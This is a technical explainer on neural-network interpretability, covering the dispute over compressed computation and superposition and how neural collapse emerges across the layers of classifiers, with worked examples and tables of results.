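A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may produce different ones. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the pairwise-AND task. A typical network had 1,000 neurons to compute the ANDs of all 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, with three inputs active. Each input and output had its own entry, so neither the inputs nor the outputs were in superposition. The neurons fed into a large trained readout, so the number of neurons was the main constraint.

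The trained networks connected every neuron to every input and every output instead of using small random subsets. Each neuron's input weights took one of two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to the weights they give the pair. With an offset of 0.05 and no other active inputs, their activations are:

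| Inputs | Both 0.1 | 0.1, −0.25 | −0.25, 0.1 | Both −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is AND. Other active inputs add noise to each neuron, but the readout reduces this noise by averaging over many neurons. Other combinations of the same four groups give XOR or any other function of the pair.

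Newgas estimates that the variance of the error falls as 1/d in this dense circuit but only about as 1/√d in the sparse construction, so the dense circuit is more accurate when few inputs are active. Each of its neurons is noisier, but it averages over far more of them. The derivation uses several unproven approximations. Weight decay, which he applied in training, also favours spreading a computation over many small weights.

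The dense circuit appeared even when the network had enough neurons to give each pair of inputs its own neuron. With 100 inputs, cruder solutions began to replace it once ten inputs were active, especially in narrow networks. Networks with a fixed random first layer developed a similar readout, and the two-valued weights improved on random ones only by a constant factor. Much of the computation may therefore have happened in the readout.

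This result complicates the circuits hypothesis because the circuit for a single AND includes every neuron. Its inputs, output and method are simple to describe, but a search for a sparse subgraph of neurons would miss it.

### The compressed-computation dispute

In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Each input x_i is usually 0 and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. The network has to output x_i + ReLU(x_i) for each input. It first embeds the inputs along 100 fixed random directions in 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection carries the embedded inputs past the neurons and adds them to the neurons' output, so the neurons should only need to supply the ReLU part.

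A network that shares nothing could compute 50 of these functions perfectly and ignore the rest. An ignored function has an average squared error, on inputs where it is active, of

½ ∫ ReLU(x)² dx = ½ × ⅓ = 0.167

where the integral runs from −1 to 1. The average over all 100 functions is half of that, or 0.083. The trained network did better, so Braun and colleagues concluded that it was computing more than 50.

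Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The random directions are not quite at right angles, with a typical overlap of about 0.03. When the residual connection carries the inputs through the embedding and back, each output therefore picks up a little of the other inputs. The neurons have to correct for this, so their real task is to output

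ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed. The benchmark of 0.083 applies to the task without M.

With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the benchmark on sparse inputs. When they removed M from a network trained with it and continued training, the loss immediately returned to the benchmark level. The network's advantage grew as M's entries got larger, up to around 0.03. The neurons also read and wrote mostly within a 50-dimensional space determined by M.

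This is good evidence that the mixing produced the advantage, although Bhagat and colleagues don't fully explain how. Weights they built from M alone beat the benchmark but didn't match the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the results come from single training runs, with no error bars.

*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about a modified version of the model. Heimersheim was also the senior author of the first paper. The modified model has no residual connection, so M is zero, and the 50 neurons must output ReLU(x_i) alone. Training minimises the fourth power of the error instead of its square.

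The change of loss matters because sharing neurons causes many small errors, while ignoring functions causes a few large ones. One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 both give a total squared error of 1. If errors are raised to the fourth power instead, the single error still gives 1, but the hundred small ones add up to only 0.01.

With squared error, the network again computed half the functions and ignored the other half. With every higher exponent tested, from 2.5 to 8, it computed all 100 functions about equally well. Under the fourth-power loss, computing half the functions perfectly and ignoring the rest would have given 28 times the trained network's loss.

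Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out most of the mechanism. Each input excites its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of ten to twelve inputs. The output weights roughly undo the input weights. When they moved one input's activations onto the neurons of another input with a set of the same size, the largest output was always the second input's. A network described by only three numbers and the list of sets came within 13% of the trained network's loss. Hand-designed sets with little overlap performed equally well.

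The two papers are compatible because they cover different networks. Bhagat and colleagues explained why the original network beat its benchmark, and the later paper confirms that a network trained on squared error without mixing does not share neurons. The later paper's own network does share them, and it computes more functions than it has neurons, but only approximately. On average, its outputs rise at about 0.81 of the correct rate, because weaker outputs also leak less into the others.

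A separate group, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), found a similar effect of the loss in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*. They trained 400 small networks and compared the least interference that any linear readout could achieve with the theoretical minimum for that many features and dimensions. With the fourth-power loss, interference was almost exactly at the minimum. With squared error, it was 19 to 32 times higher. Interference near the minimum is not itself a sign of learning, since random directions also come close to it. In 40 released sets of directions, most of them from sparse autoencoders, interference was up to 20% above the minimum and always higher than for random directions.

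Features can still share dimensions under squared error, as they do in the toy model for storing features. Shi and colleagues caution against drawing a general rule from one computing task. Language models train on yet another loss, based on the probability they assign to the correct next word.

Braun and colleagues built the original network to test methods that divide a network's weights into simple parts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their version for the same purpose, now that they understand most of how it works.

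## What is neural collapse, and how early in a network does it begin?

A collapsed layer is the opposite extreme from superposition, since it may have thousands of neurons but only C clearly different activation vectors. How much this simplifies the network depends on how complete the collapse is and how many layers follow the collapsed one.

### Training past zero error

A classifier can label every training image correctly and still have loss left to reduce. Papyan and colleagues used cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With two classes this is ln(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the correct class's logit minus the other class's logit. The network is right whenever g is above zero, but the loss keeps falling as g grows, from 0.13 at g = 2 to 0.00005 at g = 10. Training therefore keeps pushing the classes apart long after the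 network has stopped making mistakes on the training images.

Papyan and colleagues call this period the terminal phase of training. They counted it from when training accuracy passed 99.9% (99.6% for ImageNet, their largest dataset), because some training images have wrong labels that a network may never fit. They trained 480 networks for 300 or 350 epochs (passes through the data), with many learning rates. For each of the 21 combinations of dataset and network design, they analysed the network with the best final test accuracy.

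Collapse continued throughout the terminal phase. Test accuracy also rose in 18 of the 21 networks, but the median change was only 0.35 percentage points. Two of the three exceptions were trained on ImageNet.

### The four regularities

Let μ_c be the mean of class c and μ_G the average of all the class means. If every class has the same number of training images, two covariance matrices describe how the activation vectors spread out:

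Σ_W = average over images of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ_B = average over classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

The within-class covariance Σ_W measures how far images lie from their own class mean, and the between-class covariance Σ_B measures how far the class means lie from one another. Their sum is the total covariance Σ_T. The trace of each matrix, written Tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries, which is the variance summed over all neurons.

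NC1 is the shrinking of each class to its mean, or Σ_W → 0. Multiplying every activation by ten would increase Σ_W a hundredfold without changing the geometry, so Papyan and colleagues measured the spread relative to the distances between classes:

NC1 measure = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C

Σ_B† is the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B, which acts as an inverse along the directions in which the class means differ and as zero along all others. Σ_B usually has no ordinary inverse, because C class means differ along at most C − 1 directions.

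A small example has two classes, two images per class, and two-dimensional activations. The first class has activation vectors (3, 1) and (1, −1), with mean (2, 0). The second has (−1, 1) and (−3, −1), with mean (−2, 0). Every image differs from its class mean by (1, 1) or (−1, −1), so all four entries of Σ_W are 1. The only nonzero entry of Σ_B is 4, in the top left corner, so the only nonzero entry of Σ_B† is 1/4, in the same position. The trace of Σ_W Σ_B† is therefore 1/4, and dividing by the number of classes, 2, gives 0.125.

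The next table shows what happens if training moves the images closer to their means. The last column is Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_T), the share of the total variance that lies within classes.

| Difference from class mean | NC1 measure | Within-class share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.125 | 0.33 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.00125 | 0.005 |
| (0.1, 1) | 0.00125 | 0.20 |

The last two rows have the same NC1 measure, although in the last row a fifth of the variance is still within classes. That spread is at right angles to the line between the class means, so the pseudo-inverse leaves it out. In a layer with ten classes and 4,096 neurons, the NC1 measure covers at most nine directions. A low value means the classes barely overlap, but it doesn't guarantee that each class is close to a point.

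In NC2, the class means approach a simplex frame. Once μ_G is subtracted from them, their lengths become nearly equal, and the cosine between any two approaches −1/(C − 1). This value follows because C vectors of length one that add up to zero, with the same cosine between every pair, must satisfy C + C(C − 1)cos = 0. For ten classes the cosine is −0.11, an angle of about 96 degrees. Researchers usually track how much the lengths vary and how far the average cosine is from −1/(C − 1). The two classes in the example satisfy NC2 exactly from the start, since their means point in opposite directions, so NC2 can hold without NC1.

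NC3 links the class means to the final weight matrix W, which has one row per class. If the columns of M are the centred means μ_c − μ_G, and |M| is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, then

Wᵀ/|W| − M/|M| → 0

Each row of W ends up pointing towards the mean of its class. NC4 is a statement about the network's answers. The class with the largest logit becomes the class with the nearest mean:

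argmax_c (w_c · h + b_c) → argmin_c |h − μ_c|

Papyan and colleagues proved that the last two regularities follow from the first two if the final layer is the best possible one for its inputs. The step to NC4 is short. The squared distance from h to a class mean is

|h − μ_c|² = |h − μ_G|² − 2(h − μ_G) · (μ_c − μ_G) + |μ_c − μ_G|²

The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last when the centred means have equal lengths. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest dot product, and by NC3 the logits rank the classes by that dot product. The proof assumes NC1 and NC2. Other theoretical work shows that features with these two properties minimise the loss under simplifying assumptions.

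### Looking at every layer

Papyan and colleagues measured only the last hidden layer. Parker and colleagues repeated most of the measurements after each hidden layer of three networks: a plain network with six hidden layers of 4,096 neurons each, and two standard image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet18. They trained the networks on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and house numbers (SVHN), and on small photographs in ten or a hundred classes (CIFAR10 and CIFAR100). The loss was the squared error between the network's C outputs and their targets, which were 1 for the right class and 0 for the others.

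The NC1 measure fell early and soon levelled off, but the angles between class means kept moving towards the simplex frame up to the last hidden layer. The lengths of the means also became more equal with depth, though less consistently. A middle layer can therefore have compact classes whose means are still unevenly arranged.

NC4 levelled off later than NC1, which makes sense because wider angles between the class means make it easier to pick the right one. On MNIST and SVHN, picking the nearest class mean in a fairly early layer gave the same answer as the whole network on the training images. On CIFAR100, this happened only in the last layers. Replacing ReLU with either of two other activation functions changed these patterns little.

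CIFAR100 was also the exception to the fall in NC1, but a later experiment suggests that having a hundred classes doesn't by itself prevent the fall. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained the plain six-layer network again, from ten random seeds per dataset. On CIFAR100, the NC1 measure at the last hidden layer fell from 48.1 before training to 0.0013 at the end, lower than the 0.034 they found on CIFAR10. The measure also fell with depth, and it fell at every layer as training continued. Their experiment doesn't explain the earlier exception, and it doesn't cover VGG11 or ResNet18.

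### Where collapse sets in

Researchers need a cut-off to name the layer at which collapse begins. In *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023) counted a layer as collapsed if the within-class share of variance was below about 0.2. This is a much weaker requirement than Σ_W → 0, but the measure includes spread in every direction. In the small example, the first row fails this requirement and the last row is borderline.

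They trained a plain network with ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, a convolutional network with 20 layers, and ResNets of three sizes. The datasets were the same as Parker's except for CIFAR100, and the loss was again squared error. In each network that collapsed at the end, the share stayed below the cut-off from some layer onward. In those layers, the nearest class mean predicted labels about as accurately as the network did. The class means also approached a simplex frame, most closely near the output.

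NC3 needed a new definition, since a middle layer's weight matrix has no row for each class. Rangamani and colleagues compared the space spanned by the class means with the C input directions that the weight matrix amplifies most. The two aligned most closely in the collapsed layers. In the plain networks and ResNets, the matrix amplified these C directions by similar amounts and far more than other directions, so the layer mostly passed on the differences between classes.

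In the plain network on MNIST and FashionMNIST, collapse began at about the seventh of the ten layers. Rangamani and colleagues then trained networks with fixed weights in some of the upper layers. They set each fixed hidden layer to a simplex frame as large as the layer, and the output layer to one with C vectors. Fixing layers 7 to 10 did not reduce accuracy, but fixing layers below the seventh did.

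The fixed hidden layers are simpler than they sound. For a width of K, the matrix is

√(K/(K − 1)) × (I − J/K)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and every entry of J is 1. With K = 1,024, this subtracts the average activation from every neuron and multiplies the result by 1.0005. Apart from that small shift, the ReLU and a routine rescaling step, each fixed layer passes on what it receives. The experiment therefore comes close to deleting the upper layers. It shows that the network can do without trained weights there, although the lower layers had the chance to adapt during training.

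A smaller follow-up, *Leveraging Intermediate Neural Collapse with Simplex ETFs for Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, 2024), found a less sharp boundary. In a five-layer network on FashionMNIST, classifying inputs by the nearest class mean worked well from the fourth layer on.

| Layers fixed | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.02% | 89.58% |
| Last | 98.13% | 89.44% |
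| Last two | 97.59% | 89.20% |
| Last three | 96.87% | 88.50% |

Liu also tried this on a small vision transformer with three blocks. Fixing the ordinary layers in all three blocks, along with the output layer, lowered test accuracy only from 89.80% to 89.78%, even though those layers had not collapsed. The attention heads could still learn, and Liu thinks they compensated for the fixed layers. So being able to fix a layer with little effect on accuracy is not, on its own, evidence that the layer would have collapsed.

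### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, studied the same late layers differently, by training a linear probe on each layer of the network to predict the class. Probe accuracy rose with depth in the early layers, then levelled off close to the network's own accuracy. The remaining layers mainly compressed the activations. They call the early layers the extractor and the later ones the tunnel.

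They place the boundary at the first layer whose probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. If the network classifies 90% of images correctly, the probe must reach 85.5%. They also tried a stricter threshold of 98%.

| Network | Dataset | Boundary at 95% | Boundary at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 13 layers | CIFAR10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG19, 19 layers | CIFAR10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG19, 19 layers | CIFAR100 | 8 | 8 |
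| VGG19, 19 layers | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet34, 34 layers | CIFAR10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet34, 34 layers | CIFAR100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet34, 34 layers | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

VGG19 has a clear boundary, and about 60% of its layers come after it. In ResNet34 on CIFAR10, the boundary moves by nine layers when the threshold rises by three percentage points, so accuracy must rise slowly across those layers.

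Collapse happens along the tunnel, but the start of the tunnel does not mark the start of collapse. In the two-class example, when a third of the variance is still within the classes, a straight line already separates them, so a probe would make no mistakes. In VGG19 on CIFAR10, the classes contracted and their means moved apart from one layer to the next along the tunnel. The number of directions with appreciable variance fell to about ten, the number of classes.

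Masarczyk and colleagues tested this division by training VGG19 on five CIFAR10 classes and then on the other five. They saved the extractor and the tunnel after each stage and recombined them. On the first five classes, the first extractor scored 92.0% with its own tunnel and 92.5% with the second tunnel, while the second extractor scored only 50.7% with the first tunnel. The extractor seems to hold task-specific information, while the tunnel compresses whatever it receives. But the second tunnel started from the first one's weights, and tunnel layers change little during training, so the two tunnels may simply have been similar.

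Training changes the tunnel's weights only slightly, but accuracy dropped significantly when the researchers reset them to their initial values. Shorter networks trained from scratch still did about as well as the full one, provided they were at least as deep as the extractor. In *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026) use the ratio of within-class to between-class variance to find the boundary between extractor and tunnel during training, so they can cut off the later layers.

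### Larger networks and wrong labels

Most of these networks were small by current standards. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025), in *Are all layers created equal*, studied ResNets with up to 152 layers and Swin transformers, a type of vision transformer, on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and ImageNet. For each pair of classes, they divided the average of the two within-class variances by the squared distance between the two class means, then summed the results. This avoids the pseudo-inverse, which takes a lot of computation for wide layers.

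Classes became more compact with depth in all of these networks, but the last layers contributed the most. This seems to contradict the early fall that Parker and colleagues found, but the networks and measures differ, and "most" may also mean different things. If the spread falls from 100 to 10 to 1 to 0.1 over three layers, each layer removes the same proportion, yet the first accounts for 90% of the total drop. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier finding by He and Su that small networks remove a constant proportion per layer, but the larger networks that Zhou and colleagues studied departed from this pattern. *Progressive Feedforward Collapse* (2024) makes the weaker claim that every measure of collapse falls from layer to layer in well-trained ResNets.

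The deeper ResNets also had a plateau on the two CIFAR datasets. Spread fell in the early layers, hardly changed in the middle ones and fell again at the end, so a researcher who sees it level off can't assume that the remaining layers do nothing. Extra depth mainly lengthened the plateau. On CIFAR10, accuracy rose from 94.72% with 18 layers to 95.55% with 50, but only to 95.58% with 152.

Wrong labels make collapse begin at a later layer. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks* (Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul, 2022) defines a network's effective depth as the first layer at which the nearest class mean gives the training label for nearly all training images. For a ten-layer convolutional network on MNIST, allowing 1% errors, this was layer 5. With 2% of the labels replaced by random ones, it was layer 10. With 10% random labels, the network still fitted all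 of its training labels, including the wrong ones, and the nearest class mean still worked at the last hidden layer. A 7 labeled "1" looks like the other 7s, so the network has to learn that image as an exception before it can group it with the 1s.

Zhou and colleagues also trained ResNets and Swin transformers on partly random labels. The last layers, which do most of the compressing, were the most prone to memorising wrong labels. Deeper ResNets memorised more of them, while deeper transformers memorised fewer.

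### What brings collapse earlier

The studies use three different boundaries, which need not coincide even in the same network.

| Boundary | First layer at which |
|---|---|
| Start of the tunnel (Masarczyk and colleagues) | a linear probe reaches 95% of final accuracy |
| Effective depth (Galanti and colleagues) | the nearest class mean is right for nearly all training images |
| Start of collapse (Rangamani and colleagues) | the within-class share of variance drops below about 0.2 and stays there |

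Depth has the clearest effect. Galanti and colleagues trained convolutional networks of many depths on CIFAR10. In every network with at least eight hidden layers, choosing the nearest class mean classified almost all training images correctly from the eighth layer on. Masarczyk and colleagues found that the tunnel in plain networks began at the fourth layer, however many layers followed. Adding layers therefore lengthens the tail, so collapse begins earlier as a fraction of the network's depth but not at a lower layer number. Liu's vision transformers, which had one to four blocks, were an exception. Their effective depth was always one more than the number of blocks, so extra blocks added no tail.

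The boundary also comes earlier with easier data. For VGG19 and ResNet34, the tunnel started later on CIFAR100, which has a hundred classes, than on CIFAR10, which has ten. The number of images seems to matter less. VGG19's boundary was at layer 7 on both CIFAR10 and CINIC-10, which has the same number of classes but several times as many images. Width had a small and inconsistent effect. Doubling it didn't move VGG19's boundary but moved ResNet34's from layer 20 to 24.

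The evidence on the effect of the loss function is weaker. Parker and colleagues chose squared error because earlier work had found stronger collapse with it than with cross-entropy. But Galanti and colleagues used cross-entropy, and classifying by the nearest class mean still worked from the middle layers on. Neither group compared the two losses in otherwise identical networks, so these results don't show how much the choice of loss changes the layer where collapse begins.

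Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2025) proved in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* that weight decay leads to collapse in wide networks that end in at least two layers without a nonlinear function. Parker, Rangamani and Galanti all used weight decay in their experiments, with strengths from 0.00001 to 0.0005, but their networks differ in too many other ways, so we can't tell from them whether a stronger penalty makes collapse start sooner. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives how fast the NC1 measure falls from layer to layer in networks with no nonlinear functions. The rate depends on the ratio of depth to width.

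*Unpacking Softmax*, a 2025 paper on how classifiers compress their activations, describes the conditions for collapse in intermediate layers as an open question. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* disputes that classes shrink to single points even in the last hidden layer, and cites measurements of the variation that remains. A small amount of remaining variation is compatible with the figures above, which approach zero without reaching it.

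Ordinary training can also fail to produce collapse. While looking for good training settings, Rangamani and colleagues found two convolutional networks, one trained on CIFAR10 and one on FashionMNIST, in which the within-class spread stayed high until the last layer. The class means did not form a simplex frame, and the nearest class mean predicted the label poorly in the middle layers. The researchers could not identify which settings were responsible.

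## Do collapsed classes share dimensions?

The centred class means of a fully collapsed layer are more than 90 degrees apart, so their directions are not orthogonal, like those of features in superposition. How much this matters depends on which directions can be active at the same time.

### Three directions in a plane

Three directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart, are enough to show the difference:

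v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The toy model sometimes stores three features as unit vectors pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle, so every pair has a dot product of −1/2. The simplex frame for three classes has the same arrangement.

Suppose first that the directions belong to three independent features, each equal to 0 or 1. The decoder takes the dot product of h with each direction and applies a ReLU.

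| Active features | h | Dot products | Decoder's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| first | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| first and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly, and two active features are each recovered at half strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel and h is zero, just as it is when no feature is active. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder of any kind can distinguish these two inputs.

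Different mixtures of features produce the same h more often when the features vary in strength. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by assigning the three directions to red, green and blue. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) then has the same h as a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3). If at most two of the three colours may be present, each h corresponds to only one mixture, but the layer can no longer represent salmon or white.

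Now suppose that the same directions are the means of three collapsed classes. Every image belongs to exactly one class, so h is always v₁, v₂ or v₃, and the directions never cancel. A linear rule recovers the label of class i, which is 1 for images of that class and 0 for all others:

label of class i = (2/3)(v_i · h) + 1/3

For an image of class i this gives 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, and for any other image it gives −1/3 + 1/3 = 0.

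The rule works because the three labels always add up to 1. Any two of them determine the third, so all three fit in two dimensions. For C equally common classes, the correlation between two labels is −1/(C − 1), which is also the cosine between two vectors of a simplex frame.

The R² scores for the three directions show how much depends on what occurs together.

| How the three occur | Best linear decoder | Dot products, then a ReLU |
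|---|---|---|
| Independently, each on 1/3 of inputs | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Independently, each on 5% of inputs | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Exactly one at a time, each on 1/3 of inputs | 1 | 1 |

The first and last rows have the same vectors, and each vector is active equally often.

### Does this count as superposition?

The three classes are linearly superposed by Prieto and colleagues' definition, because each class's direction has a nonzero dot product with another's and a single linear decoder recovers all three labels.

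But a simplex frame saves only one dimension however many classes there are, because it fits C classes in C − 1 dimensions. A real collapsed layer doesn't need to save even that one. With ten classes and 512 neurons, it has 0.02 recoverable classes per dimension, while the superposition hypothesis requires more than 1. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which features must outnumber dimensions, and this layer would not meet it.

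The first condition also depends on whether the researcher subtracts the global mean. Three class means at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are at right angles. Their average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and subtracting it changes the first mean to (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and the other two similarly. Any two of these centred means have a cosine of −1/2, so they form the 120-degree triangle.

A ReLU makes all activations zero or positive, so class means can't be more than 90 degrees apart before centring. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* that the offset in the final layer compensates for the global mean, which is why the simplex frame appears only after centring. For features, the zero vector represents an input with no active features. A collapsed layer has no such natural zero point because every image has a class, so whether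 its directions overlap depends partly on which origin we choose.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues note some similarities between collapse and superposition but regard them as distinct. Their results suggest that features are easy to decode when their directions form a simplex frame. With d + 1 such directions, a ReLU decoder can identify any combination of active features unless all d + 1 are active, even if the features are not mutually exclusive. In their example with 50 features in 25 dimensions, by contrast, decoding fails for some combinations of only four active features.

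Their view fits a layer with plenty of room. It fits less well when classes have to crowd together, or do so anyway.

### Why classes spread out evenly

The usual explanation of collapse comes from the unconstrained features model. It leaves out the images and all but the last layer, and treats the activation vectors of the last hidden layer as free variables that training can place anywhere. Training then chooses these vectors, the final weights W and the offset b to minimise

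average cross-entropy of (Wh + b) + (λ_W/2)|W|² + (λ_H/2) Σ|h|² + (λ_b/2)|b|²

The sum runs over all training images, and the λs set the strength of weight decay. Zhu and colleagues proved that when d is at least C and all classes have equally many images, every best solution is fully collapsed. Their proof finds a lower bound on the loss and shows when a solution reaches it, but a symmetry argument leads to the same arrangement:

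1. For given W and b, all images of a class have the same best position. The penalty on |h|² makes that position unique, so the class shrinks to a point.
2. The cross-entropy depends only on the logits. Let Z be the table of logits, with one column per class. The smallest penalty on W and h that can produce Z is proportional to the sum of its singular values, the factors by which Z stretches space along its principal axes.
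3. Both this penalty and the cross-entropy are convex, so averaging several tables never gives a worse result than their average loss. Renaming the classes doesn't change the loss either. Averaging the best table over all possible renamings therefore gives an equally good one, in which all the correct logits are equal and so are all the wrong ones.
4. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged but costs extra weight. The logits of each image therefore add up to zero, and each wrong logit is −1/(C − 1) times the correct one.
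5. The penalty is lowest when each row of W points along its class mean. The logits are then proportional to the dot products between class means, so the means have equal lengths and a cosine of −1/(C − 1).

Squared error leads to the same arrangement. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that, without weight decay, a final layer that forms a simplex frame, with a suitable scale and offset, brings the squared error to zero. The rule with 2/3 and 1/3 is an example for three classes.

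Zhu and colleagues also proved that, when d is larger than C, the loss has no local minima other than the best solutions, so training can't get stuck in a worse minimum. Three training algorithms each produced collapse in ResNet18 on MNIST and CIFAR10. The researchers also trained networks with only as many dimensions in the last hidden layer as there were classes, and with the final-layer weights fixed as a simplex frame. This reduced ResNet18's memory use by more than 20% without making it generalise worse.

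The model's main assumption is that the earlier layers can map any training image to any activation vector. Large networks also collapse on random labels, which supports this assumption. But the model has only one layer of activations, so it can't explain why collapse begins several layers before the output.

### More classes than d + 1

At most d + 1 vectors in d dimensions can all be the same angle apart with negative dot products, as in a simplex frame. With more than d + 1 classes, some pairs have to be closer together than others. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies what replaces the simplex frame in networks that keep all activation vectors and weight rows at length one.

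The new arrangement is called a softmax code. Each class's point lies some distance from the convex hull of the other points, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them. A softmax code makes the smallest of these distances as large as possible. When C is at most d + 1, the softmax code is a simplex frame.

For ten classes in a plane, a regular decagon gives a distance of 1 − cos 36° = 0.19, while a simplex frame in nine or more dimensions gives 1.11. The classes are much closer together in the plane, but picking the largest dot product still always gives the right class, because a vector of length one has a larger dot product with itself than with any other vector of length one. In principle, this works for any number of classes in a plane.

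Recovering the labels with a linear rule is harder. The labels of C equally common classes vary by the same amount in C − 1 directions, and a linear decoder from d dimensions can reproduce at most d of those directions. Its average R² is therefore at most d/(C − 1), or 0.10 for a hundred classes in ten dimensions. A threshold followed by a ReLU can still recover every label exactly, because only one class is present at a time. Such classes are as sparse as possible, and they are in superposition even by the stricter definition.

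Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with ten dimensions in its last hidden layer on the hundred classes of CIFAR100. The features of each class shrank to their mean, the weights aligned with those means, and the arrangement approached a softmax code. This required a low temperature. The logits are divided by the temperature, so lowering it makes the predicted probabilities more extreme. The proof also assumes that the temperature approaches zero, and it places further conditions on the number of dimensions d and the number of classes C.

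Classes with similar meanings, such as cat and dog, often ended up close together. Forcing a different assignment of classes to positions made the model worse. A simplex frame can't show which classes are similar, because all its vectors are equally far apart.

### Classes that crowd together when there is room

Classes may also share dimensions in a wide layer. *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) extends the unconstrained features model by adding several layers with ReLUs after the free activations. It uses squared error and weight decay on every matrix. The networks have no offsets, so full collapse here means that the class means are at right angles.

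If the logits are a product of q matrices, without ReLUs between them, the smallest total penalty for a given product is proportional to the sum of s^(2/q) over the product's singular values s. For q = 2, this sum is 4 for either one singular value of 4 or four singular values of 1. For q = 8, it is 4^(1/4) = 1.41 for the single value and still 4 for the four smaller ones. With more layers, the sum comes closer to the number of nonzero singular values, which is the rank of the product. A lower rank means that the class means span fewer dimensions.

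Súkeník and colleagues constructed a solution that takes advantage of this. For ten classes, it uses five directions at right angles to each other and gives each class a different one of the ten possible pairs. In the middle layers, the first class might have the mean (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the second (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), up to a scale factor. The means of two classes have a cosine of 1/2 if the classes share a direction, and are at right angles otherwise.

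The last hidden layer then separates the classes. One of its neurons has weights (−1, −1, 1, 1, 1), which give −2 for the first class, 0 for any class that shares one direction with it, and 2 for the three classes that share none, so only those three are nonzero after the ReLU. The layer has ten such neurons, one for each pair of directions. Together they give the ten classes linearly independent activation vectors, so the final weights can recover every label.

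This solution has a lower loss than full collapse whenever there are at least three weight matrices and ten classes, or at least four matrices and six classes, even if every layer is wide enough to hold all the classes at right angles. For C classes, its middle layers need only about √(2C) dimensions. The best solutions still shrink each class to a point in the last hidden layer, so they lose only the even spacing of the class means.

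The ten classes in five dimensions satisfy the definition of superposition, and recovering them requires a nonlinear decoder. Their centred means span only four dimensions, so a linear decoder's R² is 4/9. But we can also describe the same layer as having five features at right angles, two of which are active for each class, and then there is no superposition. Which description is right depends on what we count as features, and the class labels don't determine that.

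In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR10, ordinary training also found low-rank solutions. Strong weight decay, high learning rates and narrow layers lowered the rank. With weaker decay, lower learning rates or wider layers, training often reached full collapse, even though full collapse was not the best solution.

### Depth without weight decay

Weight decay is not necessary. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studies free activations followed by several weight matrices without ReLUs, trained with cross-entropy and no weight decay. Without this penalty, the weights grow without limit. In the long run, training favours arrangements with a large margin (the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one) for a given total size of the weights.

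All matrices here, including the one containing the activations, have Frobenius norm 1. A matrix that treats r directions equally can therefore stretch each of them by only 1/√r. With fewer directions, each one shrinks less, and this advantage multiplies with every layer. We can calculate the effect for ten classes by comparing a simplex frame, which spans nine dimensions, with five pairs of opposite directions, which span five.

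| Weight matrices | Margin of the simplex frame | Margin of five opposite pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
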